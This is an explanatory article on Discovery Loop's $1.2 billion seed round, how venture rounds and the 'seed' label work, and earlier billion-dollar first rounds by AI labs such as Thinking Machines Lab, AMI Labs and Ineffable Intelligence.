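# Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion seed round and the record AI seed rounds before it

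## The company, the round and the finance terms needed to read it

In August 2026, four long-serving Google researchers and engineers launched Discovery Loop, an artificial intelligence (AI) company in Palo Alto, California. To automate research, they are building AI systems that propose an experiment, run it, learn from the result and start again, first in machine learning and later in other sciences and in engineering. The chief executive is Jeff Dean, previously Google's chief scientist. On 2 December 2026, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had closed a $1.2 billion seed round.

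A seed round is a financing that the company or a database labels "seed". Traditionally it is the first and smallest sale of shares to outside investors, so a seed round above $1 billion is unusual. Dean left out the value that investors had put on the company, which would do most to explain the round's size. Without that figure, nobody outside the deal can say how much of Discovery Loop the $1.2 billion bought.

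Two venture capital firms led the round: Radical Ventures, which has its headquarters in Toronto, and Khosla Ventures, from the San Francisco Bay Area. Lightspeed and Kleiner Perkins, also venture firms, joined them, as did Doerr Capital, the vehicle of the investor John Doerr, and Alphabet, Google's parent company. More than 200 individuals bought shares too. Dean named seven of them:

- Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, pioneers of neural networks
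- Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel-winning biochemist
- John Hennessy, a computer architect and former president of Stanford University
- Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher
- Raquel Urtasun, who works on self-driving vehicles
- Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols

Most of these people already know the founders. Hinton, Li and Cerf have all worked at Google, and Hennessy has chaired Alphabet's board. Oriol Vinyals, one of the four founders, has also joined a venture fund of LeCun's (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*). Their presence is good evidence of how well regarded the founders are in their field, but weaker evidence of what an investor without such ties would have paid.

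The $1.2 billion figure comes from the company. BNN Bloomberg's *AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026), a Reuters report from the same day, names the same investors and attributes the same sum to the company.

### The founders

Dean joined Google in 1999 and co-founded Google Brain, its deep-learning research group. Sanjay Ghemawat, who was a Google Senior Fellow, worked with him on the software that spreads storage and computation over thousands of machines. That software includes the Google File System, MapReduce (which splits one large computation into many small ones) and the databases Bigtable and Spanner. Quoc Le, another co-founder of Google Brain, invented sequence-to-sequence learning with Vinyals and Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI. The method trains a neural network to turn one sequence, such as an English sentence, into another, such as its French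 translation. Today's large language models grew out of this line of work. Vinyals was a vice-president at Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. He and Dean then led Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

Much of this account comes from the lead investor, Radical, whose partners Jacobs and Rosenberg describe Dean in *Our Investment in Discovery Loop* as "widely considered the greatest software engineer of all time". Discovery Loop's own website, on launch day, credited the founders with pioneering or leading more than twenty products, systems and methods. One is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, although the Nobel prize for that work went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Large teams built most of the things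 on the list. Even so, very few people in computing have a comparable record, and the four founders have worked together for between 14 and 30 years.

They also presented themselves to investors as managers. The newsletter The AI Corner describes a slide from their pitch deck that lists people who worked on Dean's teams at Google and later started AI companies, including founders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. Several of those companies had raised very large sums soon after they began, so the slide reminded investors of earlier chances to invest as well as of Dean's eye for talent.

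### From the pitch to the close

Some weeks before the launch, Dean described the idea to 6,000 aspiring founders at Startup School, an event run by the startup investor Y Combinator, without mentioning that he was already working on it. Small (2026) relays this from the magazine Wired in *Four Top Google Scientists Are Leaving to Start Their Own AI Company*, and adds that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, tried to persuade the group to stay. Meanwhile, the founders were showing their slides to what Dean called a handful of venture firms. Radical saw them "just a few weeks back", according to the newsletter by Jacobs and Dean that reprinted Dean's launch posts in the week of the announcement.

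Discovery Loop launched on 5 August 2026. In a memo to staff that day, which Google published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis), Pichai wrote that Google would stay involved as "a founding investor and Cloud partner". Dean's posts already named all six firms in the December announcement, with Radical and Khosla as leads, but he gave no amount. *Radical Ventures backs Google superstars’ new AI science startup* (Hemmadi, 2026) therefore reported "a round of undisclosed size".

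The round was still open at that point. Dean wrote that he and the investors would work to close it "over the next few weeks". On launch day, the company's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), wrote in the present tense that the two leads were co-leading the financing and that the firm was advising on it. The round had closed by 2 December, 119 days after the launch, but Dean did not say when. Either closing took much longer than he had expected, or the company closed the round in the autumn and waited to announce it.

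During those 119 days Discovery Loop grew from four people to 43, so the $1.2 billion round works out to about $28 million per person. Thousands of people applied within a day of the launch, Dean writes, and the founders held more than 400 interviews in person, mostly in a café because they had no office yet. The team built its own software for storing code, scheduling jobs and running experiments, and began using it on the company's models.

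Headlines conflated these events. The Korea Daily's *Discovery Loop* (2026) reported that the company secured its money "just 4 months after launch", and Stanciuc called it a four-month-old startup. That count is fair, and closer than Dean's own "three months since we launched", since 119 days is just short of four months. But the lead investors had committed by launch day, after a pitch only weeks earlier, so it is misleading to suggest that they watched the company work for four months before deciding to invest. Discovery Loop then had no office and had yet to hire its team, and its founders had not started on the infrastructure that Dean described in December. The leads had only a plan, a set of slides and the careers of its four founders to judge.

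Nothing the company did after 5 August can explain that first commitment, including the more than 5,000 automated improvement loops it claims to have run since. Later money is harder to judge because Dean has not said when the 200 or more individuals joined the round, or when the parties settled on $1.2 billion. Some investors may have joined after hearing about early results. The leads may also have had room to adjust, because an investor's commitment at this stage is usually a term sheet, a short document that sets out the price and main rights and is mostly not legally binding. Investors sign the binding contracts and provide the money at the closing.

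A public filing could settle part of the chronology. Many American startups sell their shares under Regulation D, a set of exemptions from the duty to register a share sale with the SEC, the US securities regulator. A company that does so must file a public notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale (SEC, 2026). The form shows the date of the first sale and the size of the offering, but the company does not have to give a valuation. Neither Dean nor the lead investors mentioned such a notice when they announced the financing.

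### How a venture round works

A small invented company, Alder, can illustrate the arithmetic. Its two founders own 4 million shares each, 8 million in all, and want to raise $2 million to build a prototype. Shares in a private company have no market price, so the founders have to agree on one with a lead investor, which negotiates the terms of the round and usually invests one of the largest sums. The other investors mostly accept these terms.

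Suppose the lead and the founders agree that Alder is worth $8 million as it stands. This is the pre-money valuation, the agreed value of the company before the new money arrives, and it fixes the price of a share:

$8 million ÷ 8 million shares = $1 per share

At that price, $2 million buys 2 million shares. Alder creates them for the purpose. The founders sell none of their own, and the money goes to the company. Adding it to the earlier value gives the post-money valuation:

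$8 million + $2 million = $10 million

The stake sold is the new money divided by the post-money valuation:

$2 million ÷ $10 million = 20%

If the lead puts in $1.2 million and some smaller investors supply the other $800,000, the ownership of Alder changes as follows.

| Holder | Shares before | Stake before | Shares after | Stake after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First founder | 4,000,000 | 50% | 4,000,000 | 40% |
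| Second founder | 4,000,000 | 50% | 4,000,000 | 40% |
| Lead investor | 0 | 0% | 1,200,000 | 12% |
| Other investors | 0 | 0% | 800,000 | 8% |
| Total | 8,000,000 | 100% | 10,000,000 | 100% |

Each founder's stake has fallen from 50% to 40%, though neither gave up any shares. This fall in an existing holder's percentage when a company issues new shares is called dilution. Dilution alone does not make the founders poorer, since each founder's 4 million shares at $1 are worth $4 million both before and after the round.

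Press reports often give "a valuation" without saying whether it is pre-money or post-money. If Alder's $8 million were the post-money figure, the company would have been worth $6 million before the round, a share would have cost 75 cents, and the same $2 million would have bought 25% of the company. The gap between the two readings grows with the size of the round relative to the company, so the distinction matters when a new company raises a very large sum.

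A round is oversubscribed when investors offer more money than the company takes. If investors offer Alder $4 million, the founders can accept the planned $2 million and turn the rest away, which leaves the figures above unchanged. They can instead raise $3 million at the old price, which means selling 3/11 of the company, or about 27%. Or they can use the demand to negotiate a higher price. At a pre-money valuation of $12 million, $3 million buys 20%, so the founders raise 50% more money for the stake they had planned to sell.

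Dean calls Discovery Loop's round oversubscribed, which means that, by the company's own account, it could have raised more than $1.2 billion. He has given neither the original target nor the total investors offered, so the excess could be any size.

Investors usually receive preferred shares, which carry rights that founders' shares lack. A common one is a liquidation preference, the right to be paid first when somebody buys the company. If a buyer paid only $5 million for Alder, a 20% holding would ordinarily bring its owners $1 million. Investors with a standard preference could instead take back their full $2 million, leaving $3 million for the founders. Two investors who pay the same price per share can therefore face quite different risks, so a valuation alone does not show how confident the buyers were.

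### What Discovery Loop has and has not disclosed

For Alder every number is available. For Discovery Loop the new money is known and the valuation is not. Stanciuc mentions a Business Insider report from August of talks at around $10 billion, which the company has not confirmed. Between them, the company, its law firm and its investors have made the following public:

- the amount, $1.2 billion, and the fact that the round has closed
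- the two leads, the four other firms and companies that took part, and seven of the individuals
- the legal form, a Delaware public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with shareholders' interests
- a long-term agreement with Alphabet for cloud computing
- a staff of 43, and a plan to automate machine-learning research before anything else

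These facts remain undisclosed:

- the valuation, pre-money or post-money, and with it the stake sold and the founders' dilution
- how much each investor put in, Alphabet included
- the investors' rights, such as board seats, vetoes and liquidation preferences
- the date of the closing, the original target and the sum that investors offered
- the products that the company means to sell, on which TechCrunch found few details, as *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports
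- any revenue, and the names of the few companies that have seen early results

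## What counts as a seed round, and what counts as a record

Dean called the $1.2 billion a seed round, and BNN Bloomberg and other outlets repeated the word. Whether the round is a record depends on what "seed" means, and people in venture capital use the word in at least three conflicting ways.

### Label, order and function

The easiest test is whether the company calls the round a seed round. But when Peter Walker, then head of insights at Carta, whose software keeps shareholder records for startups, tried to count seed rounds, he found that everyone had a different definition. In *What Actually Counts as a Seed Round in Startup Fundraising* (2023), he settled on a minimum of $1 million, reasoning that few founders can raise that much from friends and family.

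Other definitions depend on the order of rounds. Holloway, a publisher of business guides, explains that rounds after the seed take letters, starting with Series A. The seed round is therefore whatever comes before Series A. *Seed Stage Financing*, a glossary entry from the Institutional Limited Partners Association, whose members invest in venture funds, instead defines Series A as the first round of institutional capital, meaning money from professional investment organisations. By that definition, a first round led by two venture firms is already a Series A.

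The third kind of definition is based on what the money is for. A small sum lets founders test an idea before they have a product, and investors lose little if the idea fails. ILPA places business planning, prototypes and beta testing (trials with early users) in the seed stage. Carta's *Seed funding* places the seed stage slightly later, when founders know their market and are ready to start selling, and assigns work on the bare idea to an earlier "pre-seed" stage.

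Discovery Loop's round qualifies as a seed round by name. It also seems to qualify by order, since nobody has reported earlier outside investment, although Pichai's description of Google as "a founding investor" could mean that Alphabet invested before the others. Under ILPA's ordering, though, it would be a Series A because venture firms led it, and *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* describes it as a first institutional round.

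The round only partly qualifies as a seed round by function. The company has announced no product and has shown early results to a few companies, which is close to ILPA's beta testing. But $1.2 billion is not a small sum, and Dean writes that the team already runs experiments on a par with "much larger organizations". Finding out whether AI can automate research takes a great deal of compute, so the company has a reason to raise a large sum. But if "small" means small relative to the cost of the test, the definition no longer limits the size of a seed round.

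Ordinary startups now have to show more than before to raise a seed round. Roseanne Wincek, an early-stage investor, says that $1 million of annual recurring revenue (income from subscriptions and similar contracts) used to be enough for a Series A and is now probably what a decent seed round requires. Chittum (2026), in *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren’t getting more chances*, quotes her on the exception, "ultra-pedigree founders" who raise very large rounds "with a deck and nothing else". So "seed" now covers both companies with paying customers that raise a few million dollars and companies with no customers or product that raise hundreds of times more.

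### How PitchBook and Crunchbase assign stages

Most published rankings of seed rounds rely on one of two commercial databases, PitchBook and Crunchbase. PitchBook starts from the label. If the investors or the press release call a round seed or pre-seed, PitchBook tags it that way, according to the methodology in Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026), in *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor*. The methodology gives no upper limit on size. Other rules apply where nobody has supplied a label:

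- If the company is under two years old and the round is its first institutional investment, PitchBook tags it as pre-seed.
- If the only evidence is a regulatory filing for less than $10 million and the investors are unknown, PitchBook counts the round as seed, unless it meets the pre-seed conditions.
- For Series A and later rounds, PitchBook goes by the series of stock issued. If it does not know the series, it looks at the company's age, its earlier financing and who invested.

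Crunchbase also uses a round's label when there is one. Under a long-standing rule described in the methodology note to Crunchbase News's regular funding reports, it classifies venture rounds of unknown series by size: up to $3 million is seed, above that and up to $15 million is early stage, and anything larger is late stage.

These fallback rules give opposite results for a company like Discovery Loop. If Dean had announced the same $1.2 billion without naming the round, PitchBook's rule would have made it pre-seed, the earliest stage, and Crunchbase's would have made it late-stage. Both databases classify it as a seed round only because they use the company's own label.

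For a typical seed round, PitchBook's median is a good guide, since half of all deals are smaller and half are larger. Stanford and colleagues put the median American seed deal at $3.5 million in 2025 and $3.0 million in the first half of 2026. Discovery Loop's round compares with these as follows:

$1.2 billion ÷ $3.5 million ≈ 343

$1.2 billion ÷ $3.0 million = 400

Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion seed round is eight times the median for Series D and later rounds in the first half of 2026, which was $150 million. Companies usually raise those later rounds after years of sales.

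The median seed round shrank between those two periods, while the median for every lettered series rose. The growth in seed rounds is at the top end. Crunchbase counted 27 seed rounds of more than $100 million worldwide between the start of 2025 and the spring of 2026, according to *The Largest Recent Seed Rounds Are All For AI Companies*, an article reprinted on the crypto data site CryptoRank. Rounds of $10 million or more made up 9% of seed deals, up from 2% in 2018, but most seed deals were still for $5 million or less.

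### Hard cases

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that SpaceX bought in 2026, never reported a seed round, according to Crunchbase. In December 2023 a filing with the SEC showed that xAI had sold about $135 million of shares out of a planned $1 billion, without naming a stage. In May 2024 the company announced $6 billion and called it a Series B. Anyone who ranks companies by the first round they announced would therefore place xAI far above Discovery Loop, even though other investors had already put money in and xAI's chatbot, Grok, was on the market.

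Project Prometheus, which develops AI for engineering and manufacturing, started with even more money. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that it had $6.2 billion, about five times Discovery Loop's sum, partly from Jeff Bezos, its co-chief executive. The company did not announce a seed round or say how much Bezos had provided. His share matters when ranking companies by the size of their first round, because a founder's own money does not count as outside investment. If he supplied most of the $6.2 billion, the first round could be much smaller than the reported total.

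River AI's round is the closest to Discovery Loop's in size and timing. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, started River AI to let companies train and keep their own models. It raised $1.1 billion four months after incorporation, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *River AI raised $1.1bn* on 11 August, six days after Discovery Loop's launch. AlleyWatch's *The August 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026) lists the round as a Series A. *xAI创始人River AI获11亿美元融资 打造个人AI助手* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, describes it as seed and Series A money together and adds that River AI already charges developers to adapt open models through its service. "Series A" is a reasonable label for a company that already has a paid product, but it means that only one of these two companies appears in a ranking of seed rounds, although both were a few months old and raised almost the same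 amount.

It is harder to decide what amount to count for Unconventional AI, which Naveen Rao, formerly head of AI at the data company Databricks, founded to build more energy-efficient computing hardware for AI. PitchBook records a seed round of $475 million at a post-money valuation of $4.5 billion (Riccio, 2026, *Emerging Tech Indicator*). Rao told Bloomberg at the time that this was the first instalment of up to $1 billion. Ranking the company by the full $1 billion would more than double its recorded amount by including money it had not yet raised.

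Many of the largest rounds come in instalments or include money promised earlier, Stanford and colleagues write, and $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in the second quarter of 2026 was money that investors had already committed. It is safest to compare the sums that companies say they have raised. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion is such a sum because Dean says the round has closed, although investors may pay some of the money in a closed round later.

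A company can also raise its early money in two rounds. Ricursive Intelligence, which uses AI to design chips, raised $35 million in a seed round in late 2025 and had raised a $300 million Series A by the end of January, according to Fortune (2026). A single round of $335 million would have been one of the largest seed rounds on record, but the $35 million round looks unremarkable by itself.

Very large seed rounds did not begin with AI. In March 2022, Yuga Labs, which sells NFTs (digital collectibles whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain), raised $450 million in a seed round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. It was among the largest seed rounds before 2025. The label fit in that no earlier outside round is known. But Yuga had been selling its main collection, the Bored Ape Yacht Club, for eleven months and had just bought the rights to a rival collection, CryptoPunks. The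 money paid to expand a working business, so the round served the purpose of a seed round much less than Discovery Loop's did.

| Company and year | Sum | Label | First outside money? | Product at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery Loop, 2026 | $1.2 billion | Seed | Yes, as far as is known | None announced |
| Unconventional AI, 2025 | $475 million | Seed | Yes, as far as is known | None announced |
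| Yuga Labs, 2022 | $450 million | Seed | Yes, as far as is known | On sale |
| River AI, 2026 | $1.1 billion | Series A, or seed and Series A | Unclear | On sale |
| Project Prometheus, 2025 | $6.2 billion (press report) | None | Only in part | None announced |
| xAI, 2024 | $6 billion | Series B | No | On sale |

### Why call a billion dollars a seed

Neither Dean nor his investors have explained why they call the round a "seed", so any account of their motives is conjecture. They may have chosen the word to lower expectations. According to Holloway, most companies that raise a Series A have launched a product, found customers who clearly want it and begun to grow quickly. Investors and journalists are less likely to ask a seed-stage company for any of this. The word also leaves "Series A" free for the next round, which can then look like a step forward.

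Publicity may also have been a reason to call the round a seed. As a Series A, the $1.2 billion round would have been close in size to River AI's round and to the $1 billion that Mirendil, another AI research lab, raised in November 2026. Seed rounds above $1 billion are much rarer, and the attention can help a young company recruit.

The investors' reasons for putting in so much so early are better documented than their reasons for calling the round a seed. Stanford and colleagues point out that a very large fund can afford to buy a sizable stake before valuations climb, whereas later it might have to compete for a small one at a higher price. To such a firm, Wincek says, the difference between a $10 million and a $50 million cheque is "pretty de minimis". One guess about the label is that it might help a venture firm tell its own backers that it invested first. Another is that it might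 suit a fund whose rules restrict it to early-stage companies. The company may also simply have repeated a legal name, since lawyers often call the first class of preferred shares "Series Seed".

### What the label leaves open

Seed rounds vary so much in valuation that the label is almost no guide to a round's price. Even among the deals in Riccio's tables for the fourth quarter of 2025, which all involved at least one of 15 top venture firms, post-money valuations for seed rounds ranged from $13.2 million, for an online marketplace for women's health products, to $4.5 billion, for Unconventional AI. The stakes sold also varied widely. Dividing the amount each company raised by its post-money valuation gives a stake of about 5% for Ricursive and about 43% for NewDays, a startup that offers tools and remote consultations to improve cognitive health.

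The seed label also doesn't determine what kind of security the investors bought, or what board seats, vetoes or liquidation preferences they received. Some seed investors receive preferred shares at an agreed price. Others sign a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity", under which they pay now and receive shares later, usually when the company next sells stock at a fixed price. Walker found that SAFE rounds increasingly count as seed rounds. Carta reserves "pre-seed" for companies that have raised between $800,000 and $2 million on SAFEs and have not yet sold shares at a fixed price, but Walker (2026), in *Defining Pre-Seed With Real Quantitative Criteria*, acknowledges that others define the term differently.

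### A rule for ranking

The "seed" label has faults, but it is the most practical basis for a ranking because anyone can check it. Ranking by order requires knowing about every earlier investment, and private companies rarely publish that information. Ranking by function requires judging when a research project becomes a product, and setting a cutoff for "small" that would exclude every round large enough to contend for the record.

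The workable rule is therefore to count a round as seed if the company calls it that, or if the company gives no label and a database calls it seed. These rounds are then ranked by the amount the company says it has raised. Very large first rounds with another label or none, such as those of River AI and Project Prometheus, belong in a separate list so that they aren't left out because of their label. xAI's $6 billion round fits neither list because it was not the company's first outside money.

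Ranked this way, Discovery Loop's round is larger than the $1.03 billion round that AMI Labs raised in March 2026, which topped Crunchbase's list that spring. It is not the record, because Thinking Machines Lab raised a $2 billion seed round in 2025.

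## The earlier billion-dollar first rounds and what followed them

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and announced its $2 billion seed round that July. By the end of April 2026, two more researcher-founded labs, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, had each raised just over $1 billion. The table ranks these three rounds with Discovery Loop's and adds a smaller one, by humans&, for comparison.

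| Lab, sum and date | Founders | Months from founding | Lead investors | Valuation | Technical aim | Product at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, $2 billion, July 2025 | Mira Murati, Barret Zoph, John Schulman, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch, Luke Metz | 5 | Andreessen Horowitz | $12 billion post-money | General AI models that users can adapt | None |
| Discovery Loop, $1.2 billion, December 2026 | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le, Oriol Vinyals | 4 | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures | Undisclosed | Research automation | None announced |
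| Ineffable Intelligence, $1.1 billion, April 2026 | David Silver | About 5 | Sequoia Capital, Lightspeed | $5.1 billion post-money | AI that learns from its own trial and error | None |
| AMI Labs, $1.03 billion, March 2026 | Yann LeCun, Alexandre LeBrun and others | 4 | Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital, Bezos Expeditions | $3.5 billion pre-money | AI that models the physical world | None |
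| humans&, $480 million, January 2026 | Andi Peng, Georges Harik, Eric Zelikman, Yuchen He, Noah Goodman | About 3 | SV Angel, Georges Harik | $4.48 billion, apparently post-money | AI that helps people work together | None |

Discovery Loop's second place is provisional because Crunchbase's list of the largest seed rounds dates from the spring of 2026. In July alone, the 12 largest American rounds of all stages ranged from $200 million to $10 billion, according to AlleyWatch's *The 12 Largest US Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026). A single seed round above $1.2 billion between May and December would push Discovery Loop into third place. The fifth place of humans& is also uncertain, since other labs may have raised seed rounds of between $480 million and $1 billion.

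The valuations have to be put on the same basis before they can be compared. AMI Labs appears to have the lowest, at $3.5 billion, but that is a pre-money figure. Adding the new money gives $4.53 billion, slightly more than humans&. Thinking Machines' valuation is much higher on either basis. It was $10 billion pre-money, while none of the other three disclosed valuations exceeds $4 billion before the new money is added.

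### Thinking Machines Lab: the pitch and the price

Murati proposed to build general-purpose models that people could adapt to their own fields, rather than models specialised in programming or mathematics. Maginative's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Raises $2B Seed Round* reports that she called the goal "collaborative general intelligence", meaning AI that converses, sees and works the way people do when they collaborate. When she founded the company, she had also called research productivity "paramount" and said that it depended heavily on good infrastructure. Dean's team acted on a similar belief by spending its first days building its own software for running experiments.

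Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture firms, led the round, and Accel, Nvidia, AMD, ServiceNow, Cisco and the trading firm Jane Street joined it. The company had no revenue or product. Reuters saw the round as a sign of Murati's ability to attract investors while AI companies were competing fiercely for senior people. When Nvidia invested again in March 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also praised the lab's "world-class team". Discovery Loop's lead investors likewise had little to judge besides the founders' careers.

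Press accounts of the price differ, mostly because of the distinction between pre-money and post-money. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025) describes a valuation that rose from $10 billion during the talks to $12 billion at the announcement. But three weeks earlier, Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) had specified that the $10 billion was the value before the investment:

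$10 billion + $2 billion = $12 billion

The two figures are therefore consistent with a single price that never moved.

### What Thinking Machines built

At the time of the seed round, Murati promised a first product within "the next couple months", with a substantial open-source part. Thinking Machines released Tinker, a service for customising AI models, in October 2025. Customers choose an existing open model and train it further on their own data, using chips that the company supplies and runs. The company opened Tinker to everyone in December.

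The lab did not release a model of its own until 15 July 2026, exactly a year after the seed announcement. That model, Inkling, is open-weight, which means that anyone can download its parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). Using only some of the parameters at a time, a design called a "mixture of experts", makes a large model cheaper to run. The company itself said Inkling was "not the strongest model available today, closed or open" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

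Two more models followed in November 2026. Inkling 2 Small has fewer parameters than the first Inkling but scores far higher on a widely used index of model ability. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) lists "autoresearch" among its abilities. The company had emphasised collaboration with people, and this ability brings it closer to Discovery Loop's field. Inkling 2 Mini can run on a laptop. It passes each token through its middle layers three times, which adds computation without adding parameters. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), it beats every other open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters on two benchmarks, including a programming test on which it completed 48.2% of the tasks.

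The lab earns nothing from the model weights it gives away. Its income comes from Tinker. The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (2026) gives two estimates of annualised revenue. A reporter at The Information put it in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and TechCrunch put it at more than $100 million. Annualised figures are usually extrapolated from a recent month or quarter, and nobody outside the company has audited either number. Even the lower estimate is a lot for a service that had been fully open for nine months.

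Still, investors in the seed round backed a lab that might compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it now makes money by renting out training capacity, much of it for other developers' models. That may be a good business, but it does not yet show whether investors were right to bet that a small group of researchers could catch up with the leading labs.

Such a business also needs far more computing capacity than $2 billion can buy. In March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that it would install enough of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems to draw at least one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The first are due in early 2027. Nvidia bought more shares in the lab at the same time, for an undisclosed sum. The lab has also reportedly signed a multibillion-dollar contract with Google Cloud, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026)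 notes.

### The founders who left

Four of the six founders left within about a year of the seed round. Tulloch went to Meta in autumn 2025. Zoph, the chief technology officer, and Metz left in January 2026 for OpenAI, their former employer. Weng stepped down in July, for health reasons according to The Next Web, and OpenAI rehired her two days later. Murati and Schulman, the chief scientist, remain.

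Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, traces the January departures to a dispute over control. Zoph and two colleagues were unhappy with the company's direction and asked Murati to give Zoph the final say on technical decisions. She responded by criticising his recent productivity. The three had already been talking to OpenAI and Meta about moving together.

The losses went beyond the founders. *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, an article by Стаценко on a Russian business news site, reports that a third of the team had left by November 2026, some of them for Meta. Yet all three Inkling models came out after Zoph left. Murati had replaced him with Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use to build neural networks. These releases suggest that a well-funded lab can survive losing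 most of its founders, though it is harder to say what the lab would have built if they had stayed.

### From a $50 billion request to a $40 billion one

In November 2025, four months after announcing its $2 billion, Thinking Machines Lab was in early talks to raise more. Reuters' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines seeks $50 billion valuation in funding talks* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports a valuation of about $50 billion, with some people involved speaking of $55 billion or $60 billion. The company sought up to $5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars in new funding*. The talks failed, which The Next Web attributes partly to the departures.

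Thinking Machines Lab tried to raise money again in 2026. On 3 September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, with Accel likely to lead. The Information later changed the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion and added that Nvidia would supply about half. Many outlets had already repeated the first figure, including PYMNTS in *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*.

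Early in November, reports settled on a $5 billion round at the same $40 billion pre-money valuation, or $45 billion post-money. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a brief from a Chinese technology news site, says the company announced the start of the round on 5 November. DoNews labels the text as machine-generated, so it is poor evidence for a formal announcement. A day later, Стаценко wrote that the company was still preparing to raise the money. No closing had been confirmed by early December, so the $45 billion is a valuation under discussion, and the last confirmed valuation is still the $12 billion of July 2025.

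The Next Web calculates that the price fell by at least 20% between the two attempts, from $50 billion to $40 billion. That is correct if the $50 billion was a pre-money figure, which is unstated. If it included $5 billion of new money, the pre-money request was $45 billion and the fall was about 11%.

Who the likely buyers are matters more than that difference. Accel has owned shares since the seed round, so a high price would raise the value of its existing holding. Nvidia would be investing in a company that spends heavily on Nvidia chips, so it could recover part of the money as sales. The reporter said that even the sum and the price came from an interested party, Andreessen Horowitz, which was briefing the investors in its own funds. A $40 billion price from these investors would be weaker evidence of the company's worth than the same price from a new investor with nothing to sell it.

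### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo began by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules, played millions of games against itself, and became stronger than any earlier program at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Both programs used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher.

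Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to extend that method beyond games. He had made the case for doing so in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay with Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that language models have trouble going beyond what people already know because they learn mainly from text that people have written, and that the supply of good text is running out. A system that acts in the world and learns from the consequences, they argue, produces its own data, so it isn't limited by what people know or have written.

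The difficulty is in scoring the results. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, and AlphaZero could easily play millions of them. Few problems outside games have results that are so clear and easy to obtain. Discovery Loop faces a similar problem, and it has chosen to start with machine learning, where a computer can run an experiment and measure the result without a laboratory.

Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed led the $1.1 billion round. Nvidia, Google and a British government fund for domestic AI companies also invested. Lightspeed and Google's parent, Alphabet, then backed Discovery Loop later in the year. These two investors can own shares in both companies and need only one to succeed on a very large scale.

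### AMI Labs

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, has long argued that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. Paris-based AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) builds world models, which learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensor data, and can predict an action's effects.

LeCun laid out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Suppose a model watches a video of a glass sliding off a table. If it tries to generate the next frames, it has to guess the position of every splinter, which is impossible and mostly pointless. LeCun's proposal, the joint embedding predictive architecture, converts the scene into a compact description and predicts how that description will change. It can then learn that the glass will break and ignore where each piece lands. A robot with such a model could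 compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

Five investors co-led the $1.03 billion round, including Bezos Expeditions, which invests Jeff Bezos's money. Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota's venture arm also took part. Companies that make machines, chips and cars have a practical interest in software that understands physical objects. By contrast, Discovery Loop's published investor list is mostly venture firms and individual scientists.

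LeBrun, the chief executive, told TechCrunch when the round was announced that AMI would begin with fundamental research and that commercial uses could take years. He contrasted this with ordinary startups, which can have a product in three months and revenue in six. Given AMI's longer timetable, the lack of a product nine months after the round would be little evidence of whether the approach works. Investors also have few ways to tell slow progress from failure. LeCun has become an investor in Discovery Loop, whose founders come from the large language model tradition he criticises.

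### humans&

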